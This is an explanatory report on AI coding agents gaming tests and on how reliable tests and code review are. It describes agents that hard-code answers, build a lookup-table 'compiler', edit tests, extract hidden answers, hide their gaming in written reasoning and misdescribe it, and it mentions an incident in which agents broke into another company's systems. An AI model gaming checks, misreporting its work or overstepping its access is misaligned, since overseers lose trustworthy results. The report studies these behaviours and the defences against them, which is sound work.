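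On sound problems, nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four of these were honest attempts that missed an unusual input or ran too slowly, three were heuristic solutions and only two contained hard-coded answers. Three other heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones. At least two other attempts at hard-coding failed both the visible and the hidden tests, so comparing the two sets of results would not have identified them.

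The file check flagged six of Gemini's solutions to sound problems, but all six were correct. The models that read the programs did best. On the sound problems, GPT-5 caught every case of gaming that people had confirmed and raised one false alarm. On the flawed problems, it disagreed with the human reviewers four times, mostly where either answer was defensible. The researchers checked only a sample of the programs that no method had flagged, so they may have missed some gaming.

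### Larger programs and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests much more heavily. It had agents build 30 complete systems, from a small program that reads a data format to the core of an operating system. The reference versions range from 1,500 to 110,000 lines. Visible tests check one feature at a time, and hidden tests check several together. For a database, one visible test might combine two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in a single query.

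The main measure is a subtraction:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored on average roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. The largest gap was 21 points for systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, though, so some small systems were also hard to get right.

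The clearest case of gaming was a C compiler written by Codex. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" looked up the right output in that table instead of compiling the program. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

SpecBench's hidden tests find much more than EvilGenie's because they check whether features work together, which its visible tests never do. EvilGenie hides a random sample of one set of test cases, so a shortcut that works on the visible cases often works on the hidden ones. A contest solution is also short enough for a model to read in full, while a whole operating system is much harder to read. Finally, EvilGenie was designed to count attempts at gaming, including unsuccessful ones, while SpecBench measured how well the finished program worked.

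### Does a gap prove gaming?

Zhao and colleagues define any positive gap between visible and hidden test pass rates as reward hacking, but their own inspection of the programs doesn't support this. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. For example, one database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows did not recognize columns from a combined table. The researchers say this was not deliberate.

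Zhao and colleagues also tested the C compiler written by Carlini's 16 agents, which passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, a weakness Jones had also reported. They say the agents had developed the compiler against a test suite that contained only valid programs. It passed over 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs. The failure to reject invalid programs is an important defect, but the gap shows only that nobody had tested for it.

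Showing agents more of the difficult combinations reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler task. Some gaps therefore seem to come from hard programming problems, which extra tests do not solve.

A gap of zero doesn't prove that the work is honest or correct either. A program that fails every visible and hidden test has no gap, and neither does a heuristic solution that passes them all. A large gap is a good reason to inspect a program, but finding the cause requires reading the code.

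### How cheating changes a model's score

Gaming can also make a model's capability hard to measure. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

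| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as failures treats the model as unable to do a task it might have solved honestly. METR also notes that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ on a team's own project. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

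### Gaming under repeated attempts

Running several agents on one task gives them more chances to game the tests. Suppose that on a hard task an attempt passes honestly with probability h = 2% and by gaming with probability g = 4%. It fails the other 94% of the time. If a team makes N independent attempts and keeps any one that passes, the chance that it keeps a gamed result is

[1 − (1 − h − g)^N] · g/(h + g)

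This is the earlier selector formula applied to gamed patches, which make up g/(h + g) of the passing attempts.

| Attempts | Keeps an honest pass | Keeps a gamed pass | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 94% |
| 4 | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| 8 | 13% | 26% | 61% |
| 32 | 29% | 57% | 14% |

Two thirds of passing results are gamed, however many attempts the team makes. But with one attempt, the team usually gets no passing result and knows that the task is unsolved, while with eight it receives gamed code 26% of the time. Easy tasks carry less risk. If 60% of attempts pass honestly and 4% pass by gaming the tests, eight attempts deliver gamed code about 6% of the time.

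A search that builds on its best result so far can make this worse. In the run that produced Codex's fake compiler, an earlier step had written a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the fake compiler, a lookup table, because it scored higher on the visible tests. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents repeatedly tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a better visible score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real improvement. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. This measure includes honest overfitting, so the whole increase can't be attributed to cheating.

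Repeated feedback had a smaller effect in ImpossibleBench. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average gaming rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%, and their success rate on the ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

A selector can also choose without seeing any test results. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a model propose four or eight actions at each step of a Terminal-Bench task. Before any action was run, a stronger model chose the one most likely to make genuine progress. Accuracy improved by 5% to 10%, and the agents followed the task's instructions better. Because the stronger model had no passing result to reward, this method may encourage less gaming than a search that keeps the highest test score, but the accuracy gain alone doesn't show that it does.

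### Gaming that spreads between agents

The calculation above assumes independent attempts, but agents on a shared codebase read one another's work. In their September 2026 paper, Hu and colleagues tested whether gaming can spread this way. They took work from two of the models they had trained to game, which had 12 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They gave it to agents running on 14 models that they had not trained to game, some of them much larger.

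In the simplest test, an agent saw three to ten of a source's programs for other problems, all of which had passed the weak test setup, and then wrote its own program for a new problem. The researchers counted the new program as gamed only if it contained one of the three known tricks, passed the weak setup and failed the strict check. They did not count hard-coded answers.

| Model that saw ten examples | Gamed after examples from the 14B source | Gamed after examples from the 12B source |
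|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Most of the other open-weight models stayed near zero. The 14B model's trick looked like ordinary supporting code for tests, while the 12B model's trick had no apparent connection to the problem, which probably made other models less likely to copy it. A low rate after one attempt did not always mean a model was safe. When GPT-5.5 had seen ten examples from the 14B model and then failed its first attempt, it used a trick in 24.9% of cases after receiving the error messages.

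Gaming also spread through shared memory and written plans. When the 14B model wrote the plans, every coding model tested produced at least some gamed programs. In the setup that let both agents revise their work, the rate reached 40.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. Plans from an untrained version of the 14B model led to almost no gamed programs.

After the source had left, Hu and colleagues then passed programs along a chain of agents. Each agent learned from the previous one's results. On problems the agents found hard, gaming sometimes persisted or grew. In one such chain, comments justifying the trick became more common and more persuasive.

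They derive a simple condition for when a small amount of gaming grows:

R = kθ/u

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the chance that it games the tests after seeing exactly one gamed example, and u is its chance of passing when it has seen none. If only a small share x of the examples are gamed, the chance of seeing one is about kx. New gamed results then appear at a rate of about kxθ, and honest ones at about u. The new gamed share is therefore about Rx, where R = kθ/u. With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.4, R is 1.25 and gaming spreads. If the agent solves twice as many problems honestly, R falls to 0.63 and gaming dies out.

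Honest results had a similar effect when an agent combined several attempts. Hu's team gave the agent one program from a source and three from ordinary agents, and told it which had passed the weak setup. The final program sometimes still contained a trick when none of the ordinary programs had passed, but almost never when at least one had.

These results show that gaming can spread, but not how often it does in ordinary projects. The researchers had deliberately trained the source models to game tests and left known weaknesses in the test setup. The tasks were contest problems, not changes to a large codebase. Source models given only one of the two stages of special training caused almost no spread.

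### Protecting the tests

A team can make some kinds of gaming impossible by controlling what an agent's code can access. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced gaming almost to zero, but it also lowered the agents' success on ordinary tasks because they could no longer learn from failures. Read-only access to the tests restored their ordinary performance. It also worked well against gaming by Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it did not stop agents from writing special cases to pass them.

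*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, uses several protections against cheating. The agent's program runs under a restricted account that cannot read the expected answers or change the recorded score. A step scores zero if any test group runs fewer tests than it should. Some of the original tests are public, so the benchmark also includes modified versions with new answers. Its development included deliberate attacks on the scoring system to find weaknesses.

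The club's programmer could do something similar on a small scale by running the team's own copy of the tests in a fresh environment and keeping a few lists of names where the agent can't access them. This would catch the stored answer, but not the MacDonald mistake unless one of those lists included a pair of names that exposed it.

### Clearer instructions and a way to report failure

Prompt wording made a large difference on contest problems in ImpossibleBench. GPT-5 gamed up to 92% of the conflicting problems with loosely worded prompts and 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording helped less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

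Letting the agents end a task by flagging it for a person was more effective there. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Agents with this option also did slightly worse on ordinary tasks, perhaps because they sometimes gave up on tasks they could have solved.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, compared this approach with written rules by testing eight models on EvilGenie's nine flawed problems. Each model attempted each problem five times under each condition.

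| What the agent received | Attempts with gaming |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A short instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting problems | 15.0% |
| A written policy against gaming | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped gaming the tests, and the two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. Gomez found no loss of performance. Agents solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both. Of the reports, 99.4% correctly identified the defect in the tests.

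The size of the benefit is less certain for other projects. The experiment used only nine problems, all of them flawed, and Gomez excluded six models because they seldom gamed the tests. She also counted any change to a test file as gaming, even if the final program was correct, and such changes made up 15 of the 19 cases that remained. Still, a reporting tool is easy to add. Gomez connects the need for one to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks during a security evaluation and broke into another company's systems while looking for workarounds. OpenAI named "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of the causes.

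### Inspecting the patch and the log

Special cases and stored answers are visible in the patch, but other shortcuts may appear only in the log of the agent's actions. For example, an agent that copies the original fix from the internet leaves a patch that looks normal.

Models can detect some of this gaming by reading the records of agents' attempts, but they are less reliable on larger tasks. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 records of gamed attempts, the two models caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on contest problems. On SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case, an agent was asked to replace outdated setting names in the web framework Django, but the altered test required the program to prefer an old name. The agent complied with the test and described the result as backward compatibility, and the model checking its work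 accepted that explanation.

An agent's stated reasoning can also be misleading. Two of the four small models that Hu and colleagues trained hid or disguised about 30% of their gaming in their written reasoning, and the other two did so nearly every time. So the reviewer has to check the explanation against the code.

Asking agents to check their own work gave uneven results. In Hu's experiments, it reduced gaming for every model but did not eliminate it for most. In the earlier experiments by Zhao's team, a self-review after each improvement in the visible score reduced the share of gamed graphics programs from 78.5% to 59.1%. With the same review, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of scheduling and packing problems.

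A separate reviewing agent blocked most of the gamed programs in Hu's study. Most reviewers let more of them through when told that a program had passed the weak tests, so it may be better to withhold that result until the review is finished.

Even an imperfect reviewer helps when there are several attempts. In the earlier example with eight attempts, a reviewer that catches half of the gamed passes and accepts every honest one lowers the chance of delivering gamed code from 26% to 14%. One that catches 90% lowers it to about 3%. Real reviewers also reject some honest work, and in Hu's experiments even those that let almost no gamed code through did this. A team that relies on them will therefore lose some correct patches or have to check the rejected ones by hand.

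## Does passing the tests mean that a change is right?

An agent that never tries to cheat can still write incorrect code that passes every test, because tests cover only a few of the inputs a program will receive. Tests can also fail code that does exactly what was requested.

### Two ways a test suite can be wrong

Suppose the club charges members $40 a year, and those under 18 or aged 65 and over pay half. An agent writes this function and three tests:

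```python
def fee(age):
    if age < 18 or age > 65:
        return 20
    return 40

def test_child():  assert fee(10) == 20
def test_adult():  assert fee(40) == 40
def test_senior(): assert fee(80) == 20
```

All three tests pass, but the second comparison should be `>=`. A member who is exactly 65 pays $40 instead of $20, and no test covers that age. This is a false acceptance, in which wrong code passes its tests.

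The opposite error is a false rejection. Suppose Ana had already written her own version, with a helper function called `is_reduced` and a test that calls it. An agent's function could charge every member the right fee and still fail that test because it has no helper of that name, even though the request never mentioned one.

In the earlier formula for selectors, f is the rate of false acceptance and 1 − t is the rate of false rejection. False acceptances are harder to notice because the tests pass, whereas a false rejection leaves a failing test that somebody can look into.

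### Line coverage and mutation score

The most common measure of a test suite is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. (Coverage in best-of-N is a different measure.) The three tests above run every line of `fee`, so its line coverage is 100% even though it still contains the mistake.

Mutation score measures whether the tests would notice a fault. A tool makes many copies of the program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy:

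mutation score = faulty copies that fail at least one test ÷ all faulty copies

Copies that behave exactly like the original don't count, since no test could distinguish them. Suppose someone corrects the function to `age >= 65`, keeps the three tests and seeds ten faults.

| Seeded fault | Ages charged the wrong fee | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| `age < 18` becomes `age > 18` | 0–17 and 19–64 | Yes |
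| `age >= 65` becomes `age < 65` | 18 and over | Yes |
| `or` becomes `and` | 0–17, 65 and over | Yes |
| `return 20` becomes `return 0` | 0–17, 65 and over | Yes |
| `return 40` becomes `return 0` | 18–64 | Yes |
| `age < 18 or` disappears | 0–17 | Yes |
| `age < 18` becomes `age <= 18` | 18 | No |
| `18` becomes `16` | 16 and 17 | No |
| `age >= 65` becomes `age > 65` | 65 | No |
| `65` becomes `70` | 65–69 | No |

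The tests run every line but catch only 6 of the 10 seeded faults, a mutation score of 60%. The four they miss all affect a few ages next to a boundary, and one of them is the agent's original mistake. With added tests for ages 17, 18 and 65, the suite would catch all ten. It would still miss a version that gives the discount from age 60, so a perfect score shows only that the tests catch the seeded faults.

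### Tests that check very little

If the agent replaced each assertion with a line that prints the fee, line coverage would still be 100%, but the mutation score would fall to zero because printing a value can't make a test fail. Using the weak assertion `fee(10) is not None` instead would also give a score of zero, because all ten faulty versions still return a number.

Mocks can have the same effect. A mock is a stand-in for some part of the program or for an outside service. Suppose another function, `invoice_total`, calls `fee` to work out what a member owes:

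```python
def test_invoice():
    with patch("club.fee", return_value=20):
        assert invoice_total(age=70) == 20
```

The `patch` line replaces `fee` with a mock that always returns 20. The test checks whether `invoice_total` uses the amount it receives, but it passes with any of the ten faults in `fee`. Mocks are often sensible, for example when the real code would charge a credit card. But a mock stays the same when the real code changes, and it may have been wrong from the start, like the stand-in dictionary in Ben's test of the contact page.

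Agents seem to use mocks somewhat more than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Among commits that added or changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits introduced a mock, compared with 26% of the others. (The paper's abstract gives the 36% as a share of all agent commits, but its tables show that it applies only to test commits.)

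Part of this difference comes from comparing different projects. Within the same repository, the median rates were 36% and 28% where agents had made at least 50 commits, which the researchers class as a small effect, and the effect was negligible where agents had made 10 to 49. The comparison group may also contain some agents' work, because the researchers identified agents by the names in a commit's author and co-author fields. They counted mocks but didn't measure how many faults the tests missed, so the study is a reason to look at agents' mocks but doesn't show that their tests are worse.

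### When the code and the tests share a misreading

Even a test at the boundary doesn't help if the agent bases both the code and the test on the same misreading. Suppose the agent takes "65 and over" to mean "over 65". It writes `age > 65` and then tests the boundary with `assert fee(65) == 40`. The wrong function passes this test, and a correct one would fail it.

Measuring the tests more closely doesn't help. A mutation score compares faulty copies with the existing code, so tests that exactly match a misreading of the requirement can still catch every seeded fault. The error can also persist, because a later agent that corrects the function will see a failing test and may change the function back.

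Tests can help catch an agent's misreading of the request if their expected answers come from a source other than that agent. For example, if the request includes the sentence "a member aged 65 pays $20", anyone can turn it into a test that doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation. A second agent that writes tests from the request without seeing the code can also catch a careless misreading, but both agents can misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

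### What agents' own tests contain

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines the tests that six models wrote while trying to fix the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The simple harness recommended testing but left the details to the model. The last two columns below are averages for solved tasks in which the agent wrote a test file.

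| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved | Assertions per task | Printed values per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 5.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 7.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 3.6 | 15.9 |

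GPT-5.2 wrote too few test files for the researchers to analyze their content. In the other models' files, printed values outnumbered assertions by at least about three to one. An agent can learn a lot from printed values while it works, as a programmer does when debugging. But if a team keeps such a file and runs it automatically after every change, the prints will never make the test fail when the code is wrong.

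Depending on the model, 52% to 60% of the assertions compared the result with an exact expected value. Another 15% to 20% made only a basic check, such as whether a value existed or had the right type. Assertions that allowed a range of values or expected a particular error were rare.

Counting assertions doesn't show how many faults the tests would catch, and Chen's team did not measure how many they caught. The TEX experiment provides only partial evidence, because its agents wrote tests for bugs that people had already described.

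### Does writing tests improve the patch?

GPT-5.2 hardly wrote any tests and solved nearly as many tasks as the best model, but the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that writing tests makes little difference. Chen and colleagues therefore reran four of the models on the same 500 tasks, asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file and telling Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any.

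| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent started or stopped writing tests | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

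None of the changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, although it solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. With only one run per instruction, we can't tell how many of those results would have changed between runs with the same instruction.

The experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from writing tests. The share of tasks Kimi solved fell by 2.6 percentage points when it was told not to write test files, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Agents given this instruction could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code, so the experiment shows little about agents that don't test their work at all. For Kimi and DeepSeek, not writing test files reduced input tokens by a third to a half, but may have slightly lowered quality.

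These were also small fixes in mature projects that already had many tests. A new program may have no other tests to run.

### Do agents' pull requests come with matching evidence?

A reviewer needs tests that address the particular change, such as an integration test when a patch alters how two parts of a program exchange data. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared 1,454 pull requests by agents with the same number by people, matched by repository, date and approximate size. Dautovi and Wu expected agents to leave out evidence specific to the change more often than people did.

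Their tool makes the same kind of check at four levels, such as whether a changed function comes with a unit test, which tests that function by itself. The language model Qwen3-32B judges the first three levels from the pull request. At the fourth, a fixed rule checks for a new test or an existing test file with a similar name. The table shows the share of relevant changes that the tool classified as lacking evidence.

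| Change and matching evidence | Agents | People | Tool's agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement, with evidence that the code meets it | 64.8% | 74.0% | 4% |
| System behavior, with an end-to-end test | 56.8% | 70.1% | 32% |
| Interface, with an integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% | 60% |
| Function, with a unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% | 44% |

Agents did better at every level, though the difference for interfaces was not statistically significant. The last column shows why these results shouldn't be relied on. Dautovi and Wu had decided in advance that the tool must agree with human labels at least 80% of the time, and it fell short at all four levels. The two people who labeled the 25 test cases hardly agreed with each other, so their labels can't show how accurate the tool is. When the researchers ran the tool three times on the same pull requests, about a quarter of its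 classifications changed.

How a pull request was presented may also have influenced the model's judgments. Agents linked 29.7% of their pull requests to a reported issue, compared with 11.6% for people, and changed test files in 32.5%, compared with 23.7%. When Dautovi and Wu adjusted for these differences and for size, the agents' lead in matched evidence shrank from 16–18 points to 7–11 at the levels the model judged. At the level decided by the fixed rule, it fell from 6.1 points to −1.2, with an interval that included zero. This last result overcorrects, because adjusting for test files removes part of what the rule measures. Without the test-file adjustment, the lead was 3.1 points, and the interval still included zero.

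The simple counts are more reliable than the tool's judgments. Here, agents changed test files more often than people did. Hora and Robbes found the same pattern in the commits they studied, where 23% of agents' commits changed test files, compared with 13% of people's. Neither count shows whether the tests would catch a fault, since even a test file that only prints values would be included.

### Flawed tests in well-known benchmarks

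Benchmarks are a good place to look for errors in tests, because researchers have strong reasons to examine them. SWE-bench takes its tests from real projects. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the rest check that the patch breaks nothing else. For SWE-bench Verified, engineers removed many problems whose tests were unfair. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, was once confident that only 5% to 10% of the remaining problems were flawed.

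OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description didn't mention. One problem in the code checker pylint asks for type information in diagrams, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails.
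- In 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. One problem in the mathematics library SymPy describes a single missing root, but the original patch fixed three separate issues and the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The audit concentrated on problems that a model often failed, where unfair tests are more likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That figure amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. The true share may be higher, because the audit left out 362 problems.

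An agent can also pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't require. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the Django framework.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers who reviewed the same tasks counted 249 broken ones (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of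 the tasks are broken overall.

This audit also looked for false acceptance, where tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the reviewing agents in 4.1%. The difference suggests that missing checks are harder for an agent to spot than unfair ones, or at least harder to agree on.

The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so the best model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that accepted incomplete fixes could explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memory could explain others.

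Many of the results on selectors and parallel agents come from the same two benchmarks, so flaws like these affect them too. Comparisons between methods on the same tasks are still informative, but the absolute success rates are less certain.

### Would maintainers merge patches that pass?

Another way to check the tests is to ask the people who decide what goes into a project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified. Two of them worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

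METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so even a merged patch often fails a second review. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The models' scores were still 24 points lower on average with maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

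The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- It did not solve the problem or contained bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the first two count as false acceptances here, because the tests were never meant to judge style. So the 24-point gap overstates how often the tests passed code that didn't work. But maintainers did find patches of the first kind, which passed without properly solving the problem. They found more of these from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though 3.7 Sonnet also passed many more tests. From Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models in that respect.

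The study made acceptance less likely by giving the agents only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally have. The maintainers also had no automatic checks to run on the old code, though they knew that the patches had passed the tests. But acceptance was more likely because METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which they might otherwise have objected to. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better instructions or some feedback would fix many of the problems. Models from 2026 may also do better.

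METR also ran a small check for false rejection. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found an acceptable one for only one problem (3.7%). This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, which looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, mostly on hard problems, while METR counted correct patches that the tests had in fact rejected. An agent that fails an unfair test may have written a wrong patch anyway. METR's 31 patches were also not a random sample and came from only three projects, so false rejection could well be more common elsewhere.

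## How much agent-written code is merged unread, and how does it fare?

METR's four maintainers read every patch before deciding on it, but ordinary projects can merge a change without anyone reading it. Researchers can't easily measure how often this happens, because they can only count the traces that readers leave on a pull request.

### What a pull request's history can show

GitHub records who opened a pull request, who commented on it or approved it, and who merged it, but not whether anyone read the code. Suppose Ana reads her agent's patch line by line in her editor, finds nothing wrong and merges it without a comment. Ben comments "looks good" on another patch and approves it without opening it. A count of recorded reviews would include Ben's patch but not Ana's, even though only Ana's was read.

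Agents also make it harder to say who the author of a change is, and therefore whether the change is unreviewed. If Ana checks her agent's patch, that counts as a review if the agent is the author, but not if Ana is the author and the agent was her tool, because then she only checked her own work.

Researchers also have to identify agents' pull requests, usually by account names, branch names and commit signatures. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) points out that developers open many agents' pull requests from their own accounts. If a developer copies code from an agent without saying so, it counts as human-written, so the real differences between agents and people may be larger than the measured ones.

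### Who comments on agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, May 2026) compared reviews of agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories. The study used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, and kept repositories with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). It counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had silently approved it.

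| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Has a recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Of those, agents only | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| Of those, people and agents | 34.29% | 21.86% |
| Of those, people only | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| A person visibly took part, as a share of all | 30.1% | 30.8% |

About seven in ten pull requests had no visible human reviewer, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Agent-written pull requests got slightly more review overall, but agents did more of the reviewing.

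Under agents' pull requests, 25.92% of people's comments merely steered an agent, for example by telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.63% under people's pull requests. Another 8.55% were commands to other automatic tools. The remaining 65.53% included real criticism, but also "thanks" and "looks good to me". The researchers sorted the comments with fixed rules, which matched their own labels for 96.5% of 800 comments.

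The 30% therefore includes some pull requests on which a person only gave the agent instructions. That person may still have read the code, since it is hard to ask for a specific correction without looking at it.

In a wider sample of 33,596 pull requests by agents, which includes repositories without a human comparison group, a person took part in only 15.9%, and 61.38% had no recorded review. The mix of agents probably explains part of this. Nearly two thirds of the pull requests in this collection come from Codex. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which used the same collection, found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's.

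### Who reviewed the changes that went in

Duma's figures include pull requests that projects rejected or never decided on. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, July 2026) covers only merged ones, from 2,860 public repositories with at least ten stars. Nearly all the agents' changes date from May 2025 to February 2026. The researchers averaged the projects' individual rates so that a few huge projects would not dominate.

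| People in the review thread | Agents' merged pull requests | People's merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the pull request's author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who invoked the agent counts as the author, 74.6% of agents' changes were merged without a visible review by a second person, compared with 52.0% of people's changes. If the agent counts as the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of people's. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

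Which one to use depends on the kind of mistake. The developer didn't write the code and may well spot a bug in it, but they did write the request, so they are the person least likely to notice if it was ambiguous or mistaken. "Author-only" also means only that the author commented, which doesn't prove that the author read the patch.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the account that opened a pull request also merged it in 77.51% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.63% of people's.

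Agents' changes to infrastructure are also often merged without external review, although a mistake there can take a whole service offline. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) covers pull requests that change both a program and the files that control how it runs on servers. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of agents' pull requests of this kind were merged without external review, in a median of under 31 minutes.

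Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, counting every pull request equally. The share for pull requests written by people stayed near 14%. Most of the drop seems to come from developers commenting on their own agents' work, since review by a second person grew much less.

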